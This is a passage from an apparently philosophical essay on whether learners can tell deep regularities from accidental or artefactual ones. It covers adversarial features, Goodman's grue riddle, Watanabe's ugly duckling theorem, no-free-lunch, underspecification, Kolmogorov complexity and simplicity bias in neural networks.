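The Gibbs phenomenon is an artefact of Fourier analysis, the method with which Jo and Bengio filtered their photographs. One can approximate a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1 by adding up n waves, (4/π)(sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …). Just after each jump from −1 to 1, the sum rises to about 1.18 before settling near 1. The peak lies at a distance of π/(2n) from the jump, which is 0.31 for 5 waves and 0.013 for 125. Adding waves moves the peak closer to the jump, but its height stays at about 1.18 for any finite number of waves. One can therefore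 use the overshoot to locate the jumps accurately, but not to estimate the signal's value there.

Buckner's third example comes from his own migraines. When he lived in Germany, he cycled through a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual aura, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. He had no other auras during his stay, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but nobody would call the aura a feature of the forest.

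It would be a mistake to conclude that whatever people cannot perceive is an artefact. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor, and plumage that looks uniformly dark to us may show them strong contrasts that matter in courtship. Those contrasts are real. Networks that predict how proteins fold may likewise rely on patterns spread across the whole molecule that no chemist can interpret. To reject such patterns merely because people cannot grasp them would be anthropocentric, as Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*

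However, a statistic can be superficial without being an artefact. The grass was in the scene itself, not added by a lens or network, but it is still a poor cue for most users. An artefact also need not be superficial, since a lens flare will go on indicating a bright light in every country where people use the same lens.

### How to recognise an artefact

Buckner proposes three ways to find out whether a pattern is an artefact, one of which is to trace its origin. Early image generators often produced pictures with a faint checkerboard pattern, which contained some information about where the edges of objects lay. Researchers traced the pattern to the step size of one operation in the network, and changing that operation reduced the pattern. Buckner wants a similar account of which design choices produce which non-robust features. He starts from two kinds that Goh described. Features of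 the first kind are individually weak and fragile but can combine into a robust and useful feature, somewhat like a texture, and scientists might want to keep them. Features of the second kind mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. We lose little by discarding the mixture, because a better feature will predict the same things.

Another test is agreement across methods. Sociologists have no fully trustworthy way of questioning people, so they ask the same question in several ways and trust an answer more when it recurs. Researchers can similarly train networks by different methods and check whether the same feature appears. But Buckner admits that without knowing which design choices produce a feature, they don't know what to vary.

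*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ran a test close to this one. It used Ilyas and colleagues' procedure to make one set of pictures with only robust features and another with only non-robust features, then trained networks on each set by four methods. One method used labels. The other three had the network match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. The paper then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary pictures.

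On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. In the original work, where labelled training was the only test, the two kinds scored almost the same, 0.854 and 0.823. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method. However, robust features gave hardly any protection against adversarial changes when networks learned them by the other methods.

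The result is good evidence that the usefulness of non-robust features depends on the method, but weaker evidence that they are unreal. A network that learns to fill in hidden patches gains little from encoding a faint pattern, even if the pattern predicts the label well. By the same test, if three humans and a bird looked at the bird's plumage, the colours only the bird could see would count as unreal. Methods can also agree on a superficial feature, as four methods applied to the same photographs of cows and camels probably would by all picking up the grass.

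The remaining test is intervention, which Buckner connects with a principle from Plato's *Sophist*, that to be real is to have causal power. A pill that stops the aura changes nothing in the forest. But if chemists could use the patterns a network finds in proteins to make a protein fold differently, that would be strong evidence that the patterns are not mere artefacts. Buckner suspects that this test is too strict to apply to every feature, since some sciences may have to make do with patterns that hold in many situations. The cow example supports his doubt. Strapping a hump to a cow's back would not turn it into a camel, so the outline gives us no more control over the species than the grass does, yet we want the classifier to use the outline.

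Engineers often define artefacts as unwanted effects of processing, so even someone who knows exactly where a pattern comes from may need to know the purpose before calling it an artefact. J. J. Abrams, for example, wanted the lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film to suggest a future too bright for the camera to contain. The Gibbs overshoot could help a doctor time the sharp changes in a heartbeat recording, but mislead one who needs the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker.

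### Looking like a thing and looking to be it

Some adversarial images are less strange to people than they first seem. Zhou and Firestone used patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had modified until AlexNet, an image network, classified them as objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of these patterns and guessed which of two labels AlexNet had given each one. The other label was chosen at random from the rest of the set. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Across eight experiments with several kinds of adversarial image, including some that resemble television static, people agreed with the machine more often than chance.

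The psychologists suggest that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of labels cannot express this difference, so "bagel" may be its best answer for a round golden blob. Buckner adds that young children and adult chimpanzees also find the distinction hard, and that nobody had trained the networks to make it.

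Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much less agreement between people and the machine. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance. In the experiments that offered 48 labels for each of 48 patterns, two matches were enough to count as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that this scoring method would show about 45% agreement even if the participants were blindfolded. On average, participants matched the machine on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched it on as many as half.

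The critics then ran new experiments in which they changed the wrong answers. For example, the machine classifies one pattern with a glowing orange curve as a volcano. In one version of the test, people chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which fit such a curve. With competing labels like these, people chose the machine's answer for an average of 28.5% of the ten patterns, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it for 49.8%. For static-like images that the critics generated themselves, agreement was no better than chance.

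People and networks therefore seem to share a sense of broad resemblance in colour and curvature, which is enough to rule out "pinwheel" but not to choose between a volcano and a lamp. The networks presumably used something else to choose one label out of a thousand with more than 99% confidence. Despite this criticism, looking like a thing still differs from appearing to be that thing, because a person can add that the orange curve is neither a volcano nor a lamp. A "none of these" option would probably help a classifier only if its training also included things that merely look like cows, such as the fibreglass one outside the dairy, with labels that distinguish them from real cows.

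### What a purpose leaves undecided

One could draw a relativist conclusion from these cases. Which features are relevant depends on the task, which ones generalise depends on where people will use the system, and even the line between signal and artefact can depend on what someone wants. Perhaps calling a feature "superficial" only expresses a preference, and a learner can discover nothing about depth beyond what its users want.

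A realist can answer that a purpose determines which settings matter, but not how a feature behaves in them. We can define a feature's range as the settings in which its usefulness stays above some level, say 0.6. The range of grass then includes the country where 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels stand on grass, but not the country where both animals stand on grass equally often. These facts don't depend on anyone's interests, so a learner does have something to discover about depth. A feature is deep enough for a user if its range includes every setting that matters for the user's purpose.

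*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a formal definition with a similar structure, using one distribution for training and another for deployment. A feature is spurious if, once the core feature is known, it provides further information about the answer in training but none in deployment. Someone has to choose the deployment distribution, but whether a feature is spurious can then be measured. The definition misses an important case. If the cows are on the beach and the camels in the meadow in deployment, grass still provides information, because it now indicates a camel. Grass therefore does not count as spurious, although a classifier that had learned to associate it with cows would do very badly. Measuring the usefulness of grass in each setting avoids this problem, because usefulness becomes negative when the correlation reverses.

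One feature can be deeper than another whatever the user's purpose. If a cow's outline identifies it in every setting where grass does, and in others too, then the outline is the deeper feature for every user. But each feature may work in some settings where the other fails. In a satellite picture, a cow may be only a few pixels wide and have no visible outline, so grass is the better clue. Neither feature is then deeper for every user, and the choice between them depends on which pictures the user has.

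A relativist can still object that someone has to choose the list of settings. Dividing the list more finely makes no difference, since splitting the beach into a thousand beaches does not change whether one feature's range contains another's. Leaving settings out does matter. If the list omitted satellite pictures, the outline could be deeper than grass without qualification. Choosing the list of candidate features raises a similar problem, which Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction makes harder. Depth is therefore relative to a list, but this is a much weaker relativity than dependence on taste, because two people with opposite aims who accept the same list must also accept the same ranges.

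The realist's answer does not identify which regularities are harmful to reproduce. The link between nursing and women holds in a great many settings, and the objection to an image generator that relies on it is moral. Calling the link superficial would obscure the fact that the objection is moral. It is clearer to say that the link is fairly deep and that the generator should not reproduce it.

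## Why can a fixed sample not say which regularity is deep?

Once a user has listed the settings that matter, which features stay useful in all of them is a matter of fact, but a fixed sample may not contain enough information to determine it. Suppose two people have the same photographs, in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One wants to sort the animals and labels cows 1 and camels 0, while the other wants to sort the landscapes and labels pastures 1 and deserts 0. A learner given only the photographs and the numbers receives identical data from both people, so it has no basis for producing different classifiers. Any label it gives a cow on sand will be wrong for one of them.

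This example depends on what people want, which we wouldn't expect photographs to show. Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds has the same structure, but everyone in it wants to predict the same thing, the colour of the next emerald.

### Green and grue

Goodman held that observed cases support only lawlike generalisations. "All copper conducts electricity" is lawlike and "all the men in this room are third sons" is not, though both have the same grammatical form (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nelson Goodman*). He invented the word "grue" to show how hard it is to say what makes the difference. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a time t, say the start of 2040, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

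A gemmologist's notebook records thousands of emeralds, all green and all examined before 2040. A stone is "grue" if it is green and was examined before 2040, or if it is blue and was not. Every emerald in the notebook is therefore both green and grue, and the records fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald that a miner first digs up in 2041 should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. The grue hypothesis requires the emeralds not examined before 2040 to have been blue all along, so no stone has to change colour.

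By Bayes' theorem, the odds of green over grue after some evidence E are the odds beforehand multiplied by P(E | green)/P(E | grue), the ratio of how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. Both hypotheses make every entry in the notebook certain, so this ratio is 1. Someone who starts out thinking the green hypothesis a thousand times more probable will still think so after ten million emeralds. The evidence rules out hypotheses such as "all emeralds are red", but any preference for green over grue must come from the odds beforehand.

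The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to dismiss the word, because which predicates mention a date depends on which words one starts with. Rudolf Carnap suggested in 1947 that we can safely generalise with purely qualitative predicates, which need no mention of particular times or places. But Goodman also defined "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before 2040 and green otherwise. Someone who learned "grue" and "bleen" as a child would need a date to define "green", just as we need one to define "grue". For them, a green thing is one that is examined before 2040 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen.

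Richard Swinburne replied that "green" and "grue" still differ in use, since we can tell whether a stone is green without knowing the date, but not whether it is grue. This is true of people and also of an image classifier that receives only pixels, because it cannot apply a rule about dates to a picture that contains no clue to its date. But then whoever chose the inputs has already excluded the grue hypothesis, and that choice is prior structure. Rival hypotheses need not involve time, either. The rule "animals with this outline are cows, or camels if there is snow in the picture" fits any collection of cow photographs without snow.

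Another reply, one of the most popular according to Warren's *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (2021), is that an emerald in the notebook would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but would not have been grue. This is close to the idea of a deep regularity, which also has to hold when circumstances change. The reply helps someone who already knows that examining a stone doesn't change its colour, but the notebook contains no unexamined emeralds from which to learn this. A stubborn speaker of the other language could insist that the stone would have stayed grue, and would therefore have been blue.

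Goodman's answer was entrenchment, which depends on how often people have used a predicate, or other words for the same things, in past generalisations. "Green" is much better entrenched than "grue", which people have hardly ever used. When two hypotheses with equally good records conflict, the one with the better-entrenched predicates overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible, or fit to extend to new cases, if it has supporting cases, no counterexamples and some cases still to examine, and if every conflicting hypothesis is overridden by a better-entrenched one. If two conflicting hypotheses are equally well entrenched, we should project neither.

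Entrenchment describes what people do rather well, but *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that it does not solve the riddle. As a guide for a learner, it is at least incomplete, because a record of past usage does not explain why the usage should go on working. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* points out that entrenchment might reflect an accident of history, although W. V. Quine thought that evolution had fitted our sense of similarity to the world. Non-robust features are a difficult case for Goodman. They have no entrenchment because no human language has words for them, yet Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can use them to classify new photographs. A network that starts from random numbers also has no past usage to draw on, unless people supply some through the labels.

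Goodman showed that we cannot choose between green and grue by counting supporting cases or comparing the grammatical form of the hypotheses. He did not show that it is reasonable to expect blue emeralds, or that induction is hopeless.

### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if all predicates count equally, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. His theorem, which he named after Hans Christian Andersen's story, undermines the argument that the next emerald will be green because it will presumably resemble the earlier ones. That argument relies on the impression that two green stones are more alike than a green one and a blue one.

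The proof is a counting argument. We can treat a predicate as the set of things it is true of, so "white" is the set of white things. With n objects there are 2ⁿ such sets, because each object is either in a set or out of it. A set that contains two given objects, a and b, can include or exclude each of the other n − 2 objects, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² sets that contain both. This count doesn't depend on which two objects we chose, so every pair shares the same number of predicates. By the same reasoning, 2ⁿ⁻² sets contain a but not b, and 2ⁿ⁻² contain b but not a.

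A cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand can form 16 different sets, including the empty set. Any two of these animals appear together in four of those sets.

| Shared by the two cows | Shared by the cow on grass and the camel on sand |
|---|---|
| is a cow | is on its usual ground |
| is a cow or stands on grass | is a camel or stands on grass |
| is a cow or stands on sand | is a cow or stands on sand |
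| is an animal | is an animal |

As an illustration, Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* measures resemblance by dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. Every pair of animals then scores 4/(4 + 4 + 4), or one third.

A shorter list of properties can still leave open whether to group the animals by species or by the ground under them. Suppose the list contains only "cow", "camel", "on grass" and "on sand". The cow on grass then shares one property with the cow on sand, one with the camel on grass, and none with the camel on sand.

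For that we need weights. Suppose "cow" and "camel" each have a weight of 3, and "on grass" and "on sand" each have a weight of 1. A cow on grass and a cow on sand then share a weight of 3 out of 5, or 0.6, while a cow on grass and a camel on grass share 1 out of 7, or about 0.14. A program that groups similar things will put the cows together. If we swap the weights, it will group the animals by the ground they stand on. Every clustering program contains such a weighting, even if nobody wrote it down, because its measure of distance between pictures counts some differences more than others.

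### Which properties count?

Many philosophers would object that "is a cow or stands on sand" is a predicate but not a genuine property. On this "sparse" view, Watanabe counted the wrong things. Blumson replies that several sparse views still imply the same absurdity, that all pairs of different things are equally similar. If we admit only properties that something actually has, every such pair still scores one third. If we admit only complete descriptions, which settle everything about a thing, each thing has one property and shares it with no other, so every pair scores zero.

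David Armstrong's view lies between these extremes, but Blumson, following John Bacon, argues that it fails too. Armstrong rejects negative properties and "or" properties, but accepts "red and square" as a property if red and square are properties and something is both. Now "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and square". Armstrong has to reject this as an "or" property unless "red" and "red and square" are the same property. The same argument applies to "square", so red and square are the same property, and each thing has only one property. The argument treats logically equivalent predicates as the same property, which Armstrong accepted. This seems right for measuring resemblance, because two triangles are not doubly alike for being both three-angled and three-sided.

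Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them, so that a sparse list is the special case in which every weight is 1 or 0. He gives each property a "peculiarity" p between 0 and 1 and a weight of 1 − p, and requires that p(a or b) ≥ p(a) + p(b) whenever a and b are incompatible. An "and" property then weighs at least as much as either of its parts, and an "or" property weighs no more than either of its parts. Requiring equality would be too strict, because if red were as peculiar as yellow, and orange as peculiar as purple, "red or orange" would have to be exactly as peculiar as "yellow or purple", although red and orange things look more alike than yellow and purple things do.

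These conditions are sensible, but they give no basis for choosing between green and grue. If we take any weighting that satisfies them and swap "green and not examined before t" with "blue and not examined before t" wherever they occur, "green" gets the weight that "grue" had, and vice versa. The conditions still hold, because they concern only logical relations, which the swap preserves. The same kind of swap works for species and background. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treated the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem.

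Goodman thought the weights express what is important to us, while David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others. Even if Lewis was right, a learner would still need a way to find out which ones.

Suppose someone supplies the judgements of similarity. In 1928, Carnap hoped to recover the qualities of experience using only a record of which experiences were partly alike. His method was to form groups in which all members resemble one another and to which no further member can be added. Take six cards, coloured green-black, black, black-red, red, green and green-black-red. Two cards are partly alike if they share a colour. The method yields three groups: the cards with black, the cards with green and the cards with red.

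Goodman pointed out that this success depends on which cards are in the sample. If we add a black stripe to the plain green card, green never appears without black, and the method no longer finds a separate green group. He called this the difficulty of constant companionship. The method can also group cards that have no single quality in common. Any two of the green-black, black-red and green-red cards share a colour, so the method puts all three together, although no colour appears on all of them.

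Mattioli (2026) notes in *The Epistemology of Explainable AI* that researchers have rarely examined Carnap's work in connection with machine learning. Carnap's problem of constant companionship would be a good place to start, since a learner that has never seen a cow without grass faces the same difficulty.

### Four rules that fit

Labels show the learner which grouping people want, but they do not remove the problem on their own. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learning method has the same average score on inputs absent from its training sample, when the average is taken over all possible labelling rules with equal weight.

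The cow photographs can be reduced to two features, the colour of the ground (green or beige) and the shape of the animal (cow or camel). These features have four combinations, and a rule can label each one "cow" or "camel", so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. In the training data, every cow shape is on green and labelled "cow", and every camel shape is on beige and labelled "camel". Four of the 16 rules fit these data, and they differ only on the two combinations that never occurred.

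| Rule that fits the training data | Camel shape on green | Cow shape on beige |
|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | cow | camel |
| Go by shape | camel | cow |
| "Cow" if either feature suggests it | cow | cow |
| "Cow" only if both features suggest it | camel | camel |

In each column, two rules give "cow" and two give "camel". A learner that goes by shape gets both unseen combinations right if the shape rule is true, neither if the colour rule is true, and one if either of the remaining rules is true, so it averages one out of two across the four rules. A learner that goes by colour or tosses a coin has the same average.

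The general proof, for two labels and no labelling errors, follows the same pattern. For any input the learner has not seen, each rule that fits the data has a partner that differs from it only on that input. The partner also fits the data, and exactly one of the two agrees with the learner's guess, so the guess is right under half the rules that fit. This holds for every learner. Wolpert concluded that, averaged over rules in this way, choosing the model that does worst on held-out examples works as well as choosing the one that does best.

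Grue has the same structure. The two features are colour and whether an object was examined before t, and every object in the training sample was examined before t.

### Equal scores, different models

An ordinary test contains only the two familiar combinations, so all four rules score 100% on it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

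They introduced the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. While few people are immune, the number of infected people grows roughly as e^((β−γ)t), where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and γ is the fraction of infected people who recover per day. Early case counts therefore determine β − γ, but not β or γ separately. Suppose one model has β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, and another has β = 0.6 and γ = 0.5. Both fit an early growth rate of about 10% a day, so a health department could not choose between them by their fit to the early data. But infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first model and 1.5% in the second. The peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β/γ.

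D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in neural networks. They trained image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets things like a network's starting values. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of damaged photographs, such as pixelated ones.

Language models trained on the same data can differ even more. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. In the training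 data, a rule that checks whether two sentences share their words mostly agrees with a rule that also checks who did what, so a model could fit the data well with either. None of the 100 copies did very well on the swapped pairs, which suggests that the architecture and training somewhat favoured the cruder rule and that chance explains the differences between copies.

Training thus does not produce all the rules that fit the data with equal probability, and later work confirmed that networks often behave fairly predictably in new settings. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models across several natural shifts in data, including a change of wildlife cameras, and found that models with higher accuracy in the original setting usually had higher accuracy in the new one. The pattern failed for some kinds of artificial image corruption and for a task with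 tissue images from different hospitals. The MIT team also found that a good average can hide many exceptions. Underspecification is therefore a real risk, but its size depends on the task, and an ordinary test score does not measure it.

### Objections to the theorems

Wolpert's average gives every labelling rule equal weight, which is equivalent to assuming that a coin toss decides the label of each unseen combination. Under that assumption, the training sample gives a learner no information about the unseen combinations. The actual world may be much more orderly. Suppose that the shape rule has a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three rules has a probability of 0.1. A learner that goes by shape then gets an expected 2(0.7) + 0(0.1) + 1(0.1) + 1(0.1) = 1.6 of the two unseen combinations right, or 80%, while one that goes by colour gets 20%. Swapping the probabilities of the shape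 and colour rules swaps these scores. Learning is therefore possible, but the advantage comes from a match between the learner's bias and the world, since the training sample is the same in both cases.

The same objection applies to Watanabe. Nobody seriously believes that "is a cow or stands on sand" matters as much as "is a cow", and Blumson takes the absurd conclusion as a reason to reject equal weights. Green and grue do not seem to be on a par either, once we consider more than the notebook. We know something about why minerals have their colours, and none of it involves the year 2040. A sceptic could rewrite the chemistry in grue-like terms too, but an ordinary learner may use the chemistry it already has. That knowledge must come from outside the notebook, which contains only colours.

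A second defence of finite samples is that they can rule out many rules. Even in the small example, two labelled combinations reduced 16 rules to four. If the learner considers only N rules, a standard result says that the probability that at least one rule with an error rate above ε fits all of m independent examples is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ. With a million rules, an error rate of 1% and 2,000 examples, this is about 0.002. A few thousand photographs can therefore eliminate nearly every bad rule from a very long list.

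However, someone has to choose the list beforehand, and "bad" here means bad on new examples from the same source. The colour rule and the shape rule both make no errors in the country where the two features always agree, so the result doesn't guarantee which rule will still work where they differ.

Features seldom agree perfectly in real data, and the exceptions can show that a rule is false. If one cow in ten stands on sand and every outline is clear, the sample refutes the colour rule. But in the earlier example, where some animals were half hidden, grass predicted cows better than outline did, and a larger sample would only confirm this. It would not show how often cows stand on grass in another country.

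Finally, a learner needs to succeed only in worlds like ours. People buy emeralds without first refuting the grue hypothesis, and engineers can build a classifier without refuting Wolpert's other rules. A bias that suits the world works whether or not anyone can justify it. This seems to me the best reply to general scepticism about learning, but it concedes that the sample alone cannot show which regularity is deep, since whether a bias suits our world depends on facts outside the sample. Past successes alone cannot establish that a bias suits the world either, because a bias that works only until 2040 would have the same record so far.

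A learner with a single shuffled set of examples and no prior structure therefore cannot tell accidental regularities from deep ones. It may find excellent predictors, but it has no grounds for expecting one rather than another to hold where they disagree. Whether a learner given more than this could tell the difference remains open. None of these arguments implies that it would need an account of animals, meadows and cameras. A general preference for simple rules might supply the missing weights, and data from several settings might include the combinations that a single setting lacks.

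## Can a preference for simplicity single out the deep regularity?

A learner that knows nothing about cows or emeralds can still prefer simple rules to complicated ones. This preference would break ties between rules that fit the data equally well, and simplicity is plausibly connected to depth. If a regularity holds in many circumstances, we can state it once instead of describing each case, whereas we have to list coincidences one by one. The strongest version of this idea is that the deep regularity is whichever one compresses the data most.

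### Structure and accident in a string of digits

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin gave "simple" a precise definition in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of digits x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

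K(x) measures structure and accident together, so a learner needs some way to separate the two. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of a program that reproduces astronomical observations. The program can consist of the laws of gravity, which they call meaningful information, and the particular parameters of the observations, which they call accidental information.

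In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a way to make this division for any string x. We first describe a model, a finite set S of strings that includes x, in K(S) bits. We then pick out x from the |S| members of S, which takes log₂|S| bits. The total, K(S) + log₂|S|, is never less than K(x) by more than a small constant, because this two-part code is one way of printing x.

Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) illustrate this with an example in *Algorithmic statistics*. Their string records 1,000 coin tosses as zeros and ones, followed by 1,000 more zeros. The complexity of the whole string is about 1,000 bits. The table compares four models of it, ignoring the few bits needed to state numbers such as 1,000.

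| Model S | Bits to describe S | Bits to pick out x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 2,000 digits | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Those that end in 1,000 zeros | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Those that also begin with the first 400 tosses | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| The string x alone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Kolmogorov's structure function h(α) is the smallest value of log₂|S| among the models of x with K(S) ≤ α. In this example, it drops to 1,000 as soon as α is large enough to express "ends in 1,000 zeros". After that, each extra bit of model complexity lowers h by only one bit, until h reaches 0 when α is about 1,000. The minimal sufficient statistic is the least complex model for which K(S) + log₂|S| equals K(x). Here it is the set of strings that end in 1,000 zeros, which captures the structure of x and leaves out the tosses. The more complex models also memorise some or all of the tosses, which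 is a form of overfitting.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved a strong result in favour of this method. For any limit on the complexity of the model, the smallest set that contains x is also, to within a small error, a set in which x is as typical as possible. This holds for every individual string, even if the process that produced the data is not among the models.

### Good scores for the wrong models

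The minimal sufficient statistic may not be the structure we were looking for. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine someone restoring a scratched old recording. The model should contain the music and the general character of the noise, and leave the individual scratches to the second part of the code. But a model that contains nothing about music can achieve the same score.

A program can run all programs up to a certain length and collect the strings they print. In the coin-tossing example, one such collection of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings almost certainly contains x and takes only a few bits to describe. It scores as well as "all strings that end in 1,000 zeros", although it has nothing to do with the zeros. More complex models of this type contain information about which programs eventually stop, and two different recordings can have the same model. Vereshchagin and Shen say that this "looks like a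 failure".

One proposed repair is to accept a model only if a short program can derive it from the data and would also give an answer for any other data. This excludes some unnatural models, but not the collection in the example, because a short program can print that collection whatever the data are. Another is to choose a family of permitted models in advance. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) concludes that two-part codes require such limits.

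*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* illustrates the minimal sufficient statistic with a simple family that contains, for each k, the set of all strings of a given length with exactly k ones. If we know that a string of 1,000 binary digits contains 100 ones, we need about 464 bits to pick it out, instead of 1,000. Statisticians routinely use families like this with good results. But choosing a family introduces prior structure, because it means deciding what sort of structure the data may have.

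### Lewis's best system

David Lewis's account of laws, which balances simplicity against strength, resembles the two-part code. The laws are the theorems of the best description of the world, and any other true generalisation is an accident. The account gives the right answer about the gold and uranium spheres. The limit on uranium follows from nuclear physics, which the best description needs anyway, while the limit on gold would be an extra axiom that adds little information.

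Lewis pointed out in 1983 that a specially chosen predicate can make a description both simple and strong. Suppose the predicate F applies to everything in a world exactly like ours and to nothing in any other world. "Everything is F" is then extremely short and implies every truth about our world. To exclude it, Lewis allowed only descriptions whose basic terms refer to perfectly natural properties, which he thought scientists discover together with the laws. The balance of simplicity and strength therefore picks out laws only relative to a list of properties that it does not supply.

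### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity has a similar weakness, because the length of the shortest program that prints a string depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, we can write an interpreter in U that runs V programs. If the interpreter is c bits long, adding it to any V program gives a U program that prints the same thing, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c. The same argument works in the other direction, so if c is now the length of the longer interpreter, |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x. This result, the invariance theorem, is useful mainly because c does not depend on x.

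So if one hypothesis is more than 2c bits shorter than another in U, it is also shorter in V. For smaller differences, the order can reverse. Suppose U has basic words for "green" and "blue", and "all emeralds are grue" takes 20 more bits to express than "all emeralds are green". In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, a hypothesis h starts with a weight of about 2^−K(h), so green starts out 2²⁰, or about a million, times more probable than grue. If V instead has "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words, "green" takes more bits to express, and grue starts out about a million times more probable.

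*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) makes the same point about strings of digits. On a "natural" computer, a string of zeros is simpler than one that changes from zeros to ones partway through, but on a "gruesome" computer the string that changes is simpler.

The standard reply, which *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) sets out, is that enough data will overcome any difference in starting weights. Suppose that each new observation is four times as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival. Ten observations then cancel starting odds of about a million to one against that hypothesis, and ten more produce odds of about a million to one in its favour. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls grue a "small-n effect", which matters less as learning problems become more complicated. A speaker of the grue language could define "green" once and use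 the word throughout a long theory of minerals, so the definition would add little to the theory's length.

This is a good reply when the data keep distinguishing between the hypotheses. But the data can't distinguish green from grue until 2040, and until then the odds in the two languages remain a million to one in opposite directions. The constant c can also be too large for the sample, since an interpreter may be millions of bits long. For any finite sample, someone can design a language in which a particular wrong continuation is the simplest. *The Relativity of Induction* derives an adversarial corollary from the invariance theorem and concludes that general learning "is not quite as it seems".

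Another difficulty is that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so any real learner has to approximate Solomonoff's theory. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that computable approximations based on different languages may never agree, however much data they receive.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions whether simplicity contributes anything to the theory. Choosing a computer is mathematically equivalent to choosing starting weights for a mixture of hypotheses. The long-run guarantee depends on giving every hypothesis in the mixture some weight, but short ones don't need more weight than others.

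### What networks find simple

Neural networks seem to have their own preference for simplicity. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) relates it to Solomonoff's question of how likely a computer is to print a given string when it runs random programs. Simple strings come out far more often because short programs can print them, and a short program is more likely to turn up by chance. Researchers have often used such a bias to explain why networks do well on new data.

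Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, investigated whether the same bias also makes networks rely on shortcuts. They counted a feature as simpler if fewer straight cuts were needed to separate two classes with it. If all positive examples have values above 0.1 and all negative ones have values below −0.1, one cut is enough. If positive and negative examples occupy five alternating bands, or slabs, four cuts are needed. Both features predict the label perfectly.

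To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values across the examples, which destroyed its relation to the label. In one experiment, the data had a single one-cut feature and 249 slab features. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's score, the area under its precision-recall curve, from a perfect 1.0 to the guessing level of 0.5. Shuffling all 249 slab features at once left the score at 1.0. Yet networks trained on data with no simple feature classified every example correctly, so they were able to learn the slabs.

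The researchers then made pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied only on the digits, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only clue.

In both experiments, ignoring the complex features did not reduce accuracy on new examples from the same source, and a user might have wanted a digit classifier. Shah and colleagues therefore tested a simple feature that could predict only 95% of the labels, alongside seven-slab features that each predicted all of them. Networks of six sizes were 94.0% to 94.9% accurate on new examples, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. The same networks reached 100% when trained on the slab features alone. An extensive search over training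 settings did not improve the accuracy of networks trained on both kinds of feature.

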